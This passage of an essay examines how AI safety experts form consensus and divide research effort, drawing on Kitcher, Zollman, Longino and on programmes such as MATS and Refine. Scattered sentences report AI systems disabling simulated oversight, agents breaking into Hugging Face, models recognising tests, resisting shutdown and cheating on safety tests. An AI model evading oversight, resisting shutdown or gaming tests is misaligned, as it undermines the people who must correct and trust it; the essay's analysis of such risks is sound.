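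The omission of expert disagreement about loss of control is harder to justify. In 2025, Song and colleagues stated that experts had no consensus on how likely it was, with some calling it implausible and others likely. The 2026 section on loss of control instead reports "credible fears in the scientific community" that some AI systems may soon spread through computer networks like an invasive species. Another report had made clear five months earlier that experts still had not settled the question.

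### How the International AI Safety Report marks disagreement

World leaders asked for the International AI Safety Report at a summit in 2023, and Bengio chairs it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, but the panel only gives feedback. The writers decide what to include, and the Chair has ultimate responsibility. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments approve each line of the summary. The AI report's writers can publish a sentence that a government dislikes, but the government can then say it never agreed to it. According to the disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that support it, the individual writers or the Chair.

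Its authors don't need everyone to agree on an answer, so they can describe a dispute openly. On loss of control, they write that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others find them implausible because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The authors cite works on both sides. They also break the risk into three conditions, which lets readers ask which one a sceptic doubts: a system must have the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity.

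In the chapter on jobs, Bengio, Clare and colleagues go further and trace many disagreements among economists to one assumption about whether AI will eventually do nearly all economically valuable tasks more cheaply than people. An official who reads this knows what evidence to watch for. The summary of the loss-of-control dispute is less useful because it doesn't show how many experts are on each side. It cites six works for one side and four for the other, but those counts don't show how expert opinion divides, because nobody drew the works as a sample.

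A report like this also dates quickly. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they had begun publishing updates between editions. The February 2026 edition describes models that disabled simulated oversight in laboratories, but says AI systems did not consistently show such abilities in actual use. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. People did not permanently lose control, so the report's main conclusion stands, but anyone who relied on the February passage in August would have been badly out of date.

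### Agreeing without sharing reasons

In "Incompletely Theorized Agreements" (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how people can agree on a conclusion while disagreeing about the reasons for it. He gave the example of a law protecting endangered species, which one person may support because they think we have duties to animals and another because they want to preserve a source of medicines. Sunstein thought such agreements help people with deep differences live and act together, partly because whoever loses a decision doesn't have to give up their basic beliefs. He also warned that people can agree in this way on something unjust.

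The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement of this sort in May 2023. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. According to techyes' *Ai risk warning 22 word statement google deepmind openai*, the organisers kept it to 22 words to make it as widely acceptable as possible.

The statement's signers did not have to agree on how likely extinction is, how or when AI would kill people, or what anyone should do about it. Someone who gives extinction only a 0.1% chance, about as low as the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, could still sign, because a 0.1% chance of eight billion deaths is eight million expected deaths. Song and colleagues quote the statement as an example while discussing how likely loss of control is, but a signature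 is weak evidence about that.

The same Center organised a statement against Anthropic in November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. Four of Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the 2023 statement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). Nobody had to change their mind for this to happen, because the 2023 signatories had agreed that the risk mattered, but not on whether a company that worries about it should build powerful AI.

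The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 initial signers. They wrote that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* explains one of the complaints, that in February Anthropic had dropped a commitment to pause development on its own if it lacked adequate safety measures. WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* reports that Amodei answered some of this criticism when the shares began trading, promising that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control.

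The signers are unlikely to have shared a view of the danger. Tegmark, who signed, accused Anthropic of privately driving the race towards systems that its own leaders say could cause human extinction. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) lists another signer, Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist, who wants AI to advance faster. Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* quotes him as giving an existential catastrophe from advanced AI a "zero or near zero probability". That was in 2023, and he may have changed his mind. Someone who still held that view could sign because of the phrase about concentrated power, and someone with Tegmark's view because of the phrase about human control.

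The range of signers is therefore good evidence that distrust of Anthropic extended well beyond one camp, but poor evidence about how dangerous its models are. If half the signers think a system may escape human control and the other half think this practically impossible, we can't count all their signatures as evidence of that danger. Exame makes the related point that the letter is an accusation about the company's conduct, not a technical test of its models.

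An agreement can leave out reasons and still be specific about what to do. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits the careful wording. The signers asked for preparation, not an immediate slowdown, and they did not spell out the full threat, so people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risk. This letter is more useful to an official than the 2023 statement because it specifies an action and who should take it. People who agree only on preparation may well disagree again when somebody proposes using the tools.

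### Can agreement hide uncertainty?

The climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in "The Limits of Consensus" (2007) that a panel seeking agreement may leave out what it understands least. Their main example was that year's IPCC report, which projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range excluded any future acceleration of ice flow in Greenland and Antarctica, because the models of the time could not capture it. The panel disclosed this, but readers could easily remember the range and forget the qualification. In 2013, with better estimates of ice flow, the panel projected 26 to 82 centimetres for the end of the century.

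Oppenheimer and colleagues wanted to keep the panel but have it examine disagreements and unlikely but serious outcomes as carefully as the points of agreement. The panel did something close to this in 2021, when it gave a likely range for sea-level rise and added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high. Authors can therefore agree on a text that includes what they don't know. The Singapore authors could do the same by restoring the passage about loss of control and adding the range of probabilities that contributors give.

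### Selection and pressure

The philosopher Miriam Solomon has argued that groups who discuss a question until they agree can do worse than the same people judging separately. Members defer to confident colleagues or keep quiet about evidence that doesn't fit, so the group loses what the dissenters knew. In *Making Medical Knowledge* (2015), she also argued that the medical conferences usually took place after specialists had already reached a consensus, so the panels' public deliberations mostly added authority to an existing view.

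Organisers can reduce the pressure by collecting anonymous ratings before anyone speaks, as in a Delphi study, and by publishing the first ratings as well as the last. Anonymity doesn't correct for an unrepresentative panel, so organisers can also put the finished sentences to a random sample of the field. Even a late consensus can be useful, because a clear statement of what specialists already think saves time for the many doctors who don't follow the research on every disease.

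The Singapore Consensus fits Solomon's description quite well. Its drafters started from existing agendas and the text was published within two weeks of the first meeting, so much of the agreement probably existed beforehand. A funder from outside the field can still use it to learn what researchers consider important. But its agreement with the International AI Safety Report adds little support, because the two are not independent. Bengio chairs the Report and helps steer the Consensus. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann worked on the Report and helped coordinate the writing of both editions of the Consensus. The Consensus also draws on the Report's text.

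### When agreement is evidence

In "When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?" (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller argued that we may infer from experts' agreement that they know something only if knowledge explains the agreement better than pressure, shared bias or luck. He gave three conditions that help rule out these other explanations. The experts should use the same basic terms and standards of evidence, several different lines of evidence should appear to support the conclusion, and the experts should come from varied backgrounds.

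The other explanations matter because they make agreement weaker evidence that a claim is true. Suppose you give a claim a 50% chance of being true. If experts would agree on it 90% of the time when it is true and 30% when it is false, their agreement should raise your estimate to 75%. But if the organisers invited mainly believers, the experts might agree 95% of the time when it is true and 90% when it is false, and their agreement should raise your estimate only to about 51%.

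The claim that some models can recognise when they are being tested meets Miller's conditions fairly well. Developers and outside evaluators have both observed it, in models from different companies, and contributors from many countries accept it. The 2023 extinction statement does not meet the conditions. Its signers came from varied backgrounds, but they had no common standard for how likely a risk must be to count as a priority, and much of the evidence was theoretical. A reader who wants to know how large the risk is should therefore look at the signers' arguments rather than their number, though the statement may still be true and the signers reasonable.

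Miller's demand for shared standards conflicts with Sunstein's case for agreements that leave out the reasons. Organisers who want people to act together can leave the standards vague, but those who want to show that something is true have to make them explicit. Organisers who want both could publish two lists, one of findings with the confidence in each, and one of requests that people support for different reasons. The shutdown paper's author and reviewer could then both sign the request for research on long tasks without seeming to agree about stable goals.

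### A checklist for readers

Someone judging a consensus document can ask:

1. Who received an invitation, who declined, and does the group resemble the field?
2. Who wrote the first draft, and from which documents?
3. Is each sentence a finding, a forecast, a value judgement or a problem to work on?
4. Could people on both sides of the main dispute sign this sentence? If so, it can't support either side.
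5. What counted as agreement, and where can a reader find the objections, with reasons and numbers?
6. How confident are the authors, and what do they think about unlikely but severe outcomes?
7. Does the agreement rest on several independent lines of evidence, or on documents by the same people?
8. When did the authors stop collecting evidence, and what would make them revise the text?

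## Keeping several approaches going

A funder of research on long tasks still has to choose whose approach to support. The shutdown paper's author would look for a stable goal and try to train models to have a harmless one. The reviewer would look for the habits that make a model ignore an instruction to stop, and train them away one by one. Giving all the money to the reviewer's group would often be a mistake, even for a funder who thinks the reviewer is probably right, because the field needs only one approach to work, and its chances may be better if a few people pursue an approach that most of them expect to fail.

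### Ten researchers and two approaches

The philosopher Philip Kitcher made the best-known argument for this in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagined chemists choosing between two methods for finding the structure of an important molecule. All of them sensibly pick the more promising method, but only the other one could have solved the problem, so it remains unsolved.

Suppose that the funder can pay ten researchers, and that the reviewer's approach, A, has a 70% chance of being the right one and the author's approach, B, has a 30% chance. Each person on the right approach has a 30% chance of solving the problem, independently of the others, so *n* people on it succeed with probability 1 − 0.7ⁿ. Nobody on the wrong approach succeeds. If all ten work on A, the chance of a solution is

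0.7 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) ≈ 0.68

If six work on A and four on B, it is

0.7 × (1 − 0.7⁶) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7⁴) ≈ 0.85

| People on A and B | Chance that A solves it | Chance that B solves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 68.0% | 0% | 68.0% |
| 9 and 1 | 67.2% | 9.0% | 76.2% |
| 8 and 2 | 66.0% | 15.3% | 81.3% |
| 6 and 4 | 61.8% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| 5 and 5 | 58.2% | 25.0% | 83.2% |

Moving one person from A to B costs less than one percentage point, because nine others are still working on A, and it gains nine points. Kitcher gives a general formula for cases like this. If *N* people are available, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances that the two approaches are right, and *k* measures how quickly extra people raise the chance of success, the best number to put on the first approach is

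*n* = (*kN* + ln(*p*₁/*p*₂)) / 2*k*

Here *k* is about 0.36 and the formula gives 6.2, so six people should work on A. The formula also implies that everyone should work on A when *kN* is smaller than ln(*p*₁/*p*₂).

Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it, so all ten researchers could believe in A while four of them pursued B. Kitcher replied that this doesn't remove the puzzle, because someone who works alone and wants the truth should also pursue the theory most likely to be true. In his view, pursuing B makes sense only because other people are already working on A. His historical example is the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when calculations seemed to show that no force could move a continent. Geology benefited from having a few people like du Toit, even if he was unreasonable.

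### How credit divides the researchers

Most scientists choose their own approach, so Kitcher asked whether ambition could lead them to divide themselves among several. Suppose the solution brings a prize, and everyone on the successful approach has an equal chance of winning it. If all ten researchers are on A, each has a 6.8% chance of the prize. The first to move to B would have a 9% chance, so one person will move. A second person can then raise their chance from 7.5% to 7.7% by moving too. A third would lower theirs from 8.2% to 6.6%, so nobody else moves. The researchers end up split eight to two, with an 81% chance of a solution, even if none of them is concerned about the good of the field.

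Michael Strevens developed the idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets all the credit, and someone who makes it a week later gets none. Strevens argued that this rule, though it looks unfair to those who come second, helps to spread scientists efficiently over rival research programmes. He compared it with a scheme that rewards people for how much they add to their programme's chance of success. In the example, this scheme would produce the best split, six to four. When eight people are on A and two on B, the eighth person on A adds 1.7 points to the chance of a solution, while a third person on B would add 4.4, so someone moves from A to B.

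Credit is a much weaker incentive when the second approach is unlikely to be right. With ten people on approach A, the field gains from moving one of them to approach B if B has more than about a 4% chance of being right. But the person who moves gains only if B's chance is above about 24%. An approach with a 10% chance would therefore attract nobody, although somebody should be working on it. Funders can do the most good in such cases by paying for the unpopular work.

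Kitcher found that ambition also fails to spread researchers across approaches when an approach yields nothing until enough people work on it. If B needs at least two people, the first to leave A would have no chance of the prize. So nobody leaves, even though two who left together would both be better off. Kitcher's solution was to rely on the head of a laboratory, who can switch approaches and take the graduate students along.

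The researchers also have to know what everyone else is doing. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easy project and a hard one. With full information, the scientists divided themselves much as Strevens had predicted. When each could see only a little over a third of the others, most worked on the easy project, and when each could see less than about an eighth, all of them did. A scientist who sees few colleagues on the easy project thinks it still needs people. Alignment researchers mostly co-write papers within their own group and misjudge their colleagues' views on some questions, so they could easily make this mistake.

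Credit doesn't always go to the person who came first, either. Rubin and Schneider (2021) argue in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that individual scientists credit whoever they happen to have heard of, so well-connected researchers accumulate more credit. James Sakoda published a computer model of segregation one journal issue before Thomas Schelling published a special case of it, but social scientists call it the Schelling model. A researcher at an obscure institution who expects the same treatment has less reason to take a risk on approach B.

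Finally, real researchers can't switch approaches as easily as the researchers in Kitcher's model. Someone who has spent six years learning to prove theorems about agents can't start training language models next month. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, therefore attributes the way scientists divide their work partly to institutions. Training programmes and hiring committees determine much of this division before researchers can respond to incentives.

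### Sharing results too quickly

In Kitcher's example, the chances of A and B stay fixed while people work. In practice researchers learn as they go, and they can abandon a good approach after a few bad results. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this problem with a model that he took from economics. Clinicians have an old drug that works for exactly half of their patients and a new one that works for either 50.1% or 49.9%. The simulation goes as follows:

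1. Each clinician starts with a random degree of confidence that the new drug is better.
2. Those who are more than 50% confident give it to 1,000 patients. The others use the old drug, which teaches them nothing about the new one.
3. Each sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to, and updates their confidence by Bayes's rule.
4. They repeat this until everyone has given up the new drug, or everyone is almost certain that it is better.

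Suppose the new drug really is better, but helps only one extra patient in a thousand. In nearly half of all trials, fewer than 500 patients will recover. A clinician who is 52% confident in the new drug and sees 480 recoveries drops to 48% and goes back to the old one. If all her colleagues see her results, their confidence falls too, and a few such trials in the same round can make everyone give up on the new drug. After that, nobody collects the data that would reveal the mistake. People who wrongly prefer the new drug, by contrast, keep testing it and so correct their mistake.

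Zollman compared a network in which all clinicians see each other's results with a ring in which each sees only two neighbours' results. The ring took longer to agree but was more often right. An unlucky trial of the better drug reaches only two other clinicians in the ring, so someone further round keeps testing that drug until the evidence for it is clear. Strong initial opinions can have the same effect. When Zollman added them in a later version, the fully connected network became the most reliable one. But when he combined strong opinions with few links, many groups had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds. He concluded that a field benefits from diversity that lasts for a while and then ends.

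Zollman's real example was stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria and concluded that none could live in the stomach. His stain did not show the relevant species well. Most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and it regained support only in the 1980s, through work by Barry Marshall and Robin Warren that later won a Nobel Prize. Zollman suggested that medicine might have done better if fewer people had read Palmer's study or more had been too stubborn to believe it.

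The ulcer case supports stubbornness better than it supports isolation. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with success, but could not get his results published and was eventually fined. In Zollman's ring, an isolated dissenter like him keeps an alternative available, but other doctors could not learn from Lykoudis because his results never reached them. A second study with a different stain would probably have helped more than having fewer people read the first.

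### A narrow range of cases

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran Zollman's model with many other settings, at least 10,000 times for each. They found that the ring's advantage depends on his choice of an extremely small difference between the drugs, with the new drug helping one extra patient in a thousand. With ten clinicians, if the new drug helps one extra patient in a hundred, the ring is right more often by less than two percentage points. If it helps 2.5 extra patients in a hundred, the advantage disappears.

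Larger groups also need less protection from bad luck. With 100 clinicians and Zollman's original drugs, clinicians in the fully connected network found the better drug 99.12% of the time, and those in the ring found it 100% of the time. But the connected network took 20 rounds on average and the ring took 1,977, and few fields would accept waiting about a hundred times as long to gain less than one percentage point.

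Poor communication therefore helps only when a small group has little data and the options are hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that withholding data would be an odd response to a shortage of it. They recommend letting everyone see everything while making sure that some people keep testing the option that looks worse, or requiring more data before anyone rejects a theory. In related simulations by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, people sometimes tried the option they thought worse. The ring still did better when they did this rarely, but the connected network did better when they did it often enough. *The Mix Matters* similarly reports that moving towards a colleague's opinion harmed inquiry only if scientists worked mainly on whatever they thought most likely to be true.

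Alignment may be in the narrow range. In 2025 only about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, spread over many approaches, and in the experiment by Baig and colleagues, safety researchers agreed little about which of two proposals was better. However, the model leaves out a great deal. Alignment researchers dispute what counts as success, whereas clinicians can count recoveries. Researchers can also learn about an approach without working on it, by reading an argument against it.

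Rosenstock and colleagues think such models show how something might happen in a real field. We should rely on a result only if it survives changes to the model, or if we know that the field meets the model's conditions. The advantage of poor communication doesn't survive such changes, and nobody knows whether alignment meets the conditions. The need for a temporary variety of opinions, however, held up in every model they examined. The models therefore give a funder a reason to keep paying somebody to test an unpopular approach, but not a good reason to discourage conferences or publication.

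### Finding approaches that nobody has tried

Both kinds of model start with a list of options, but in a young field the right approach may not be on anyone's list. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), by Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon, addresses this problem by representing possible approaches as points on a map, where height stands for the importance of what scientists would find there. Scientists see the height of a point only after somebody has visited it. Followers head for places where others have done well, and mavericks avoid ground that others have covered. In the simulations, mavericks found the peaks much more efficiently than followers did, and adding a few mavericks made the followers more productive.

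Jason McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson later found errors behind some of these results, and showed that seeking novelty is not always the best strategy. Pöyhönen (2017) extended the model and found that a mixture of strategies helps only when the problem is hard enough, which resembles the result for networks. Alignment is probably hard enough, but a funder can't learn from the models how to find or train a maverick. Adam Shimi, who wants alignment to keep several paradigms, tried to find or train some in 2022.

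### Refine: an attempt to train mavericks

Shimi worked for Conjecture, an AI company in London, and called his programme Refine. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) explains the reasoning behind it. No existing approach seemed likely to solve alignment completely, so the field needed people with very different ideas. But most training programmes paired newcomers with established researchers. Newcomers learned useful things from their mentors but also absorbed their mentors' assumptions about what the problem is. They later found it hard to see the problem any other way. People who worked alone avoided this but got almost no feedback.

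Refine was meant to provide feedback without the assumptions. Instead of specialists, it had one generalist mentor, Shimi, who would look for value and faults in any approach. Before starting, participants read only five posts, each by a researcher with a different view of alignment. They spent two weeks discussing the history and philosophy of science and how to think about alignment, then ten weeks proposing ideas, getting criticism and writing. Shimi selected people first for resourcefulness, then for unusual ideas, and last for their understanding of alignment. Four of the five participants came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

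Refine aimed to produce researchers with their own, radically different agendas. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), published a few weeks after the programme ended, Shimi scored the result 0 out of 5. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established ones. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. The participants also published around 25 posts and said they would highly recommend the programme, but Shimi did not count this towards the aim.

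He blamed the recruitment first. He had advertised on websites and in chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that many alignment researchers belong to. The applicants were similar in many ways, and there was no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strictly for people who could generate their own ideas, put up with the hardships of independent research, and change their minds. Finally, he would have given participants a detailed understanding of alignment sooner, with an overview of current research and more practice at finding flaws in it.

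The last remedy may conflict with the first. A linguist might bring a new idea, but a quick tour of current research would also teach them how current researchers see the problem, which Refine was supposed to avoid. The generalist mentor had assumptions too, and much of the discussion was about Shimi's own ideas, so participants may have absorbed one set of assumptions instead of another.

A score of 0 out of 5 is weak evidence that such programmes can't work. Few people ever start a research agenda. Even if Refine had given each participant an impressive 10% chance of doing so, there would still have been a 59% chance that none of the five succeeded. Three months is also a short time to develop a new approach and show that it is any good. Shimi's account is more useful as a warning that a programme can select for unusual people and still end up with a fairly uniform group.

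Shimi did not plan a second round. He had come to doubt the goal of training people to find new approaches, because it left the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation. He thought that could be right if there was plenty of time, but he preferred to work on the question himself.

### How training programmes choose topics

The largest programme of the kind Shimi criticised is MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with mentors. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes the programme as a set of streams, each with its own mentors and a shared research agenda. Newcomers therefore mostly start from questions that somebody already thinks are worth asking, which is efficient if the existing agendas include the right one.

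According to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, MATS grew from 63 fellows and 20 mentors in its *Winter 2024* round to about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. The ratio fell from about three fellows per mentor to slightly more than one, so a single mentor's assumptions now reach a smaller share of newcomers. Whether variety has also grown depends on how much the mentors differ from one another, which these counts don't show.

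Fellows also become more independent with time. *Applying to MATS* reports that about three-quarters of them continue for another 6 to 12 months, when they are expected to direct much of their own research. But admission to this stage depends partly on the mentor's endorsement, so a fellow who concludes that the mentor's whole approach is mistaken might reasonably keep quiet until after being admitted.

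Selection can make a programme more uniform without anyone intending it. *MATS fellow selection* analyses several rounds of applications and finds that coding test scores predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of fellows' work. This may be partly because people with low scores were seldom admitted, so nobody could see how they would have done. Even so, information from the applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three rounds. About 2,200 people applied for the 120 places in summer 2026. A programme that rejects about 95% of its applicants, and can't predict very well which of them will succeed, would lose little by reserving a few places for people with unusual ideas.

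### How funders choose topics

Funders usually publish a list of topics and invite proposals. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in 21 areas. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, announced that July with £15 million, grouped many of its questions by discipline, including complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science. Grouping questions by discipline may attract the kind of outsiders Refine failed to reach, though they will still be answering questions that people in the field wrote.

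Among safety papers at AI conferences, adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to make a model fail, was the largest area from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability overtook it in 2023. Only nine of 2,328 such papers were about AI control, although Google DeepMind's safety team expects to rely on control more. These counts are incomplete because companies and non-profits publish much of their safety work elsewhere. Topics are also an imperfect measure of how varied the research is, because two interpretability researchers may disagree about whether models have goals, while researchers on 21 different topics could all assume that future systems will resemble today's language models. A funder who wants to know how varied its grants are should list the main assumption behind each one and add up the money for each assumption.

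A field may not gain variety just by growing. Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) studied about 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a subject produced more papers, citations went disproportionately to already well-known papers, the list of most-cited papers changed less, and new papers were less likely to displace older work. Chu and Evans suggest that readers who can't keep up with so many papers fall back on the ones everybody knows, so a new idea gets too little attention to catch on. Their finding is a correlation, and some subjects may have settled on the right foundations just as they grew. Alignment is also still far smaller than the largest subjects they studied. But the finding gives some reason to doubt that the next thousand alignment researchers will bring new approaches, since they may all read the same few papers.

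A funder can counteract this by setting aside a fixed share of its money for approaches that its reviewers think are less likely to succeed. It can also have reviewers remove the proposals that don't qualify and then choose among the rest by lottery, as New Zealand's Health Research Council has done for some of its exploratory grants since 2013. A lottery stops reviewers from consistently ranking new ideas just below the funding cutoff, though it doesn't favour those ideas.

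### The case for concentration

Under Kitcher's own formula, it is sometimes best to put everyone on one approach. Suppose each of the ten researchers has only a 5% chance of solving the problem on the right approach, instead of 30%. With all ten on A, the chance of a solution is 28%, and with the six–four split it is 24%. The problem is now so hard that even the tenth person on A adds more than the first person on B would. If alignment is like this, spreading a few hundred people over a dozen approaches could leave every approach short of people. Nobody knows how much one more researcher adds to any approach, so Kitcher's argument alone is not enough to determine how widely the field should spread.

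Small groups also duplicate each other's work. Each builds its own software, invents its own terms and trains its own newcomers, and may rediscover a result that another group published under a different name. If ten groups of six each need two people for this kind of work, it occupies 20 of the 60 researchers, whereas a single group of 60 might need only eight. Kuhn's argument for commitment also counts against dividing researchers into small groups, since people who share methods can build on one another's results without first translating them.

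The worst risk is that a field will keep supporting weak work because it is different. Once a funder pays for variety, researchers have a reason to exaggerate how unusual their ideas are. An approach with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success adds very little, even if nobody else is working on it. It also takes money, and someone may spend ten years on it that could have gone to better work. Testing an approach gains a field nothing if the field can't then drop it, which is the problem illustrated by Zollman's groups that never reached agreement.

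Time pressure can also be a reason either to agree quickly or to keep several approaches going. Slow agreement is more harmful if very capable AI systems will arrive soon. But if everyone has worked on the wrong approach, the field may not have time to try another, and no one will have experience with the alternative.

On balance, these arguments favour a few well-staffed approaches over one or a dozen. They also favour sharing results freely and paying people to stay with a less popular approach for a limited period. The funder in the example could pay seven people to work on the reviewer's approach and three on the author's. If the estimates are right, this is about half a percentage point worse than the best split, but it guards against the possibility that both approaches are harder than they look. The funder should publish in advance what it expects the smaller group to show within three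 years. If the author's group has by then predicted which models resist shutdown, it should get more people. If it has only explained why its predictions failed, the money should go to a third approach.

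## Answering dissent and reopening settled premises

Suppose the three years run out and the author's group has predicted nothing. The funder moves its money to a third approach, but the author keeps submitting papers about stable goals, each with a longer reply to the previous referees. The editor must decide how long the journal should keep reviewing them.

### The duty to answer

The philosopher Helen Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that researchers can't see all of their own assumptions, so they need critics who don't share them. In her view, a field is objective to the extent that such criticism can change what its members believe. Lee and Schunn explain that this makes objectivity a matter of degree, and a property of communities and their procedures rather than of individuals. Rolin (2021) lists the four norms Longino set out for these communities in *The Fate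 of Knowledge* (2002). The table applies them to two kinds of gatekeeper.

| Norm | An editor should | A forum moderator should |
|---|---|---|
| Venues for criticism | Publish replies and failed replications where readers of the original paper will see them | Keep critical comments visible |
| Uptake of criticism | Make authors answer serious objections, and correct claims that don't survive | Ask people who repeat a claim to deal with the best reply to it |
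| Shared standards | Publish the criteria for acceptance and explain rejections by them | Write the rules down and apply them to popular members too |
| Tempered equality of authority | Ignore an author's employer and school, but give weight to relevant training | Give a newcomer's good argument the same hearing as a well-known member's |

Uptake of criticism doesn't require agreement with it. In autumn 2026 Nathan Calvin, a critic of AI companies, published nine complaints about Anthropic, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered at length. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of the matters better, defended two policy changes as necessary for flexibility, and called the other four ordinary business. Calvin may not be satisfied, but readers can now see which complaints the two still dispute. Longino would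 also want to know whether Anthropic later did anything differently.

Dissenters also have a duty to respond to criticism. If the reviewer's group has shown that models trained on long tasks learn separate habits, the shutdown paper's author should address that result in their next paper. If dissenters didn't have this duty, answering them could take up all of a field's time. An objection that takes an hour to write may take a day to answer, so five critics who each spend an hour a day can keep five researchers busy full time.

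### When a field may stop answering

Climate scientists have had this problem for decades. The Social Science Research Council describes how conservative think tanks, with money from large companies and foundations, cast doubt on conclusions that climate scientists had long agreed on. Cook (2020) adds that such attacks force scientists to respond to one unhelpful demand after another. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, tried to say when dissent of this kind harms science. They proposed four conditions, and thought that dissent which meets all of them is harmful:

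1. Wrongly rejecting the accepted claim would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates the field's established standards.
3. The dissenters accept risks to the public in order to spare producers.
4. Producers and the public are largely different people.

Climate denial seems to fit. If the denial is wrong, people in hot and low-lying countries will suffer most, while fossil fuel companies lose money if governments act on the accepted view. A 2009 paper by John McLean, Chris de Freitas and Bob Carter illustrates the second condition. They argued that El Niño, a natural cycle in the Pacific, explains most of the variation in global temperature, and said publicly that this left little room for human influence. But their method removed any steady long-term trend from the data, so it could not have detected the warming in dispute.

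Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann think such criteria can miss harmful dissent and wrongly flag good dissent. Miller reports their first objection in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*: people who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or that childhood vaccines are safe, go against the interests of drug companies, so their dissent is harmful but doesn't meet the third condition. Good dissent can be flagged because researchers often disagree about whether somebody has broken a standard. One group sees a signal where another sees noise, and the majority can call the minority's method a violation. In *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?*, Intemann and de Melo-Martín (2014) also reject two simpler tests, one requiring dissenters to take up criticism and the other requiring them to share some standards with everyone else. In *Who's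 Afraid of Dissent?* they call it misguided and dangerous to target dissent as an obstacle to policy.

Their worry is more serious in alignment than in climate science. Suppose a researcher at an AI company argues, against most of the field, that the company's next model is safe to release. An error could do severe harm, the company profits from the release, and the public bears most of the risk. The argument therefore meets three of the four conditions regardless of its quality. The verdict then depends on whether the research broke established standards, and alignment has few of those. An editor who applied the conditions strictly would be suspicious of almost all reassuring research from companies, including any that is correct.

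Miller tries to rescue the idea by counting dissent as inappropriate if it comes from a politically illegitimate process, distributes the risks of error unfairly, or uses a standard of evidence outside the workable range. The third condition is the most useful to an editor. In Miller's example, a researcher employed by industry fed ladybugs on genetically modified corn, and almost all of them died after eight days. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the corn was safe. A reader can see the flaw without knowing who paid for the research. The same is true of McLean and colleagues' method, and would be true if an AI developer ended a safety test just before the point at which earlier models had begun to cheat.

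Miller's other two conditions require political judgements that a journal editor has no special competence to make. The two sides may also disagree about who is at risk. Thabo Mbeki, as president of South Africa, took seriously the view that AIDS drugs cause the symptoms doctors blame on HIV. Someone who believes this will think that treating patients with these drugs puts them at unfair risk. Miller would go by whichever view is more likely to rest on knowledge, but deciding that again depends on the evidence.

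An editor who judges arguments rather than people doesn't need a theory of bad dissent. The journal answers each objection once, in public, and keeps the answer accessible. If the next submission contains a new result, a new prediction or a flaw in the published answer, the editor sends it to referees. Otherwise, the editor returns it with a reference to the earlier exchange and an explanation of what would change the decision. Under this policy, a company that funds doubt gains little by repeating an objection, because the repetition no longer takes up referees' time. The shutdown paper's author loses only the right to have the same argument reviewed a fifth time.

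### Calling a theory pseudoscience

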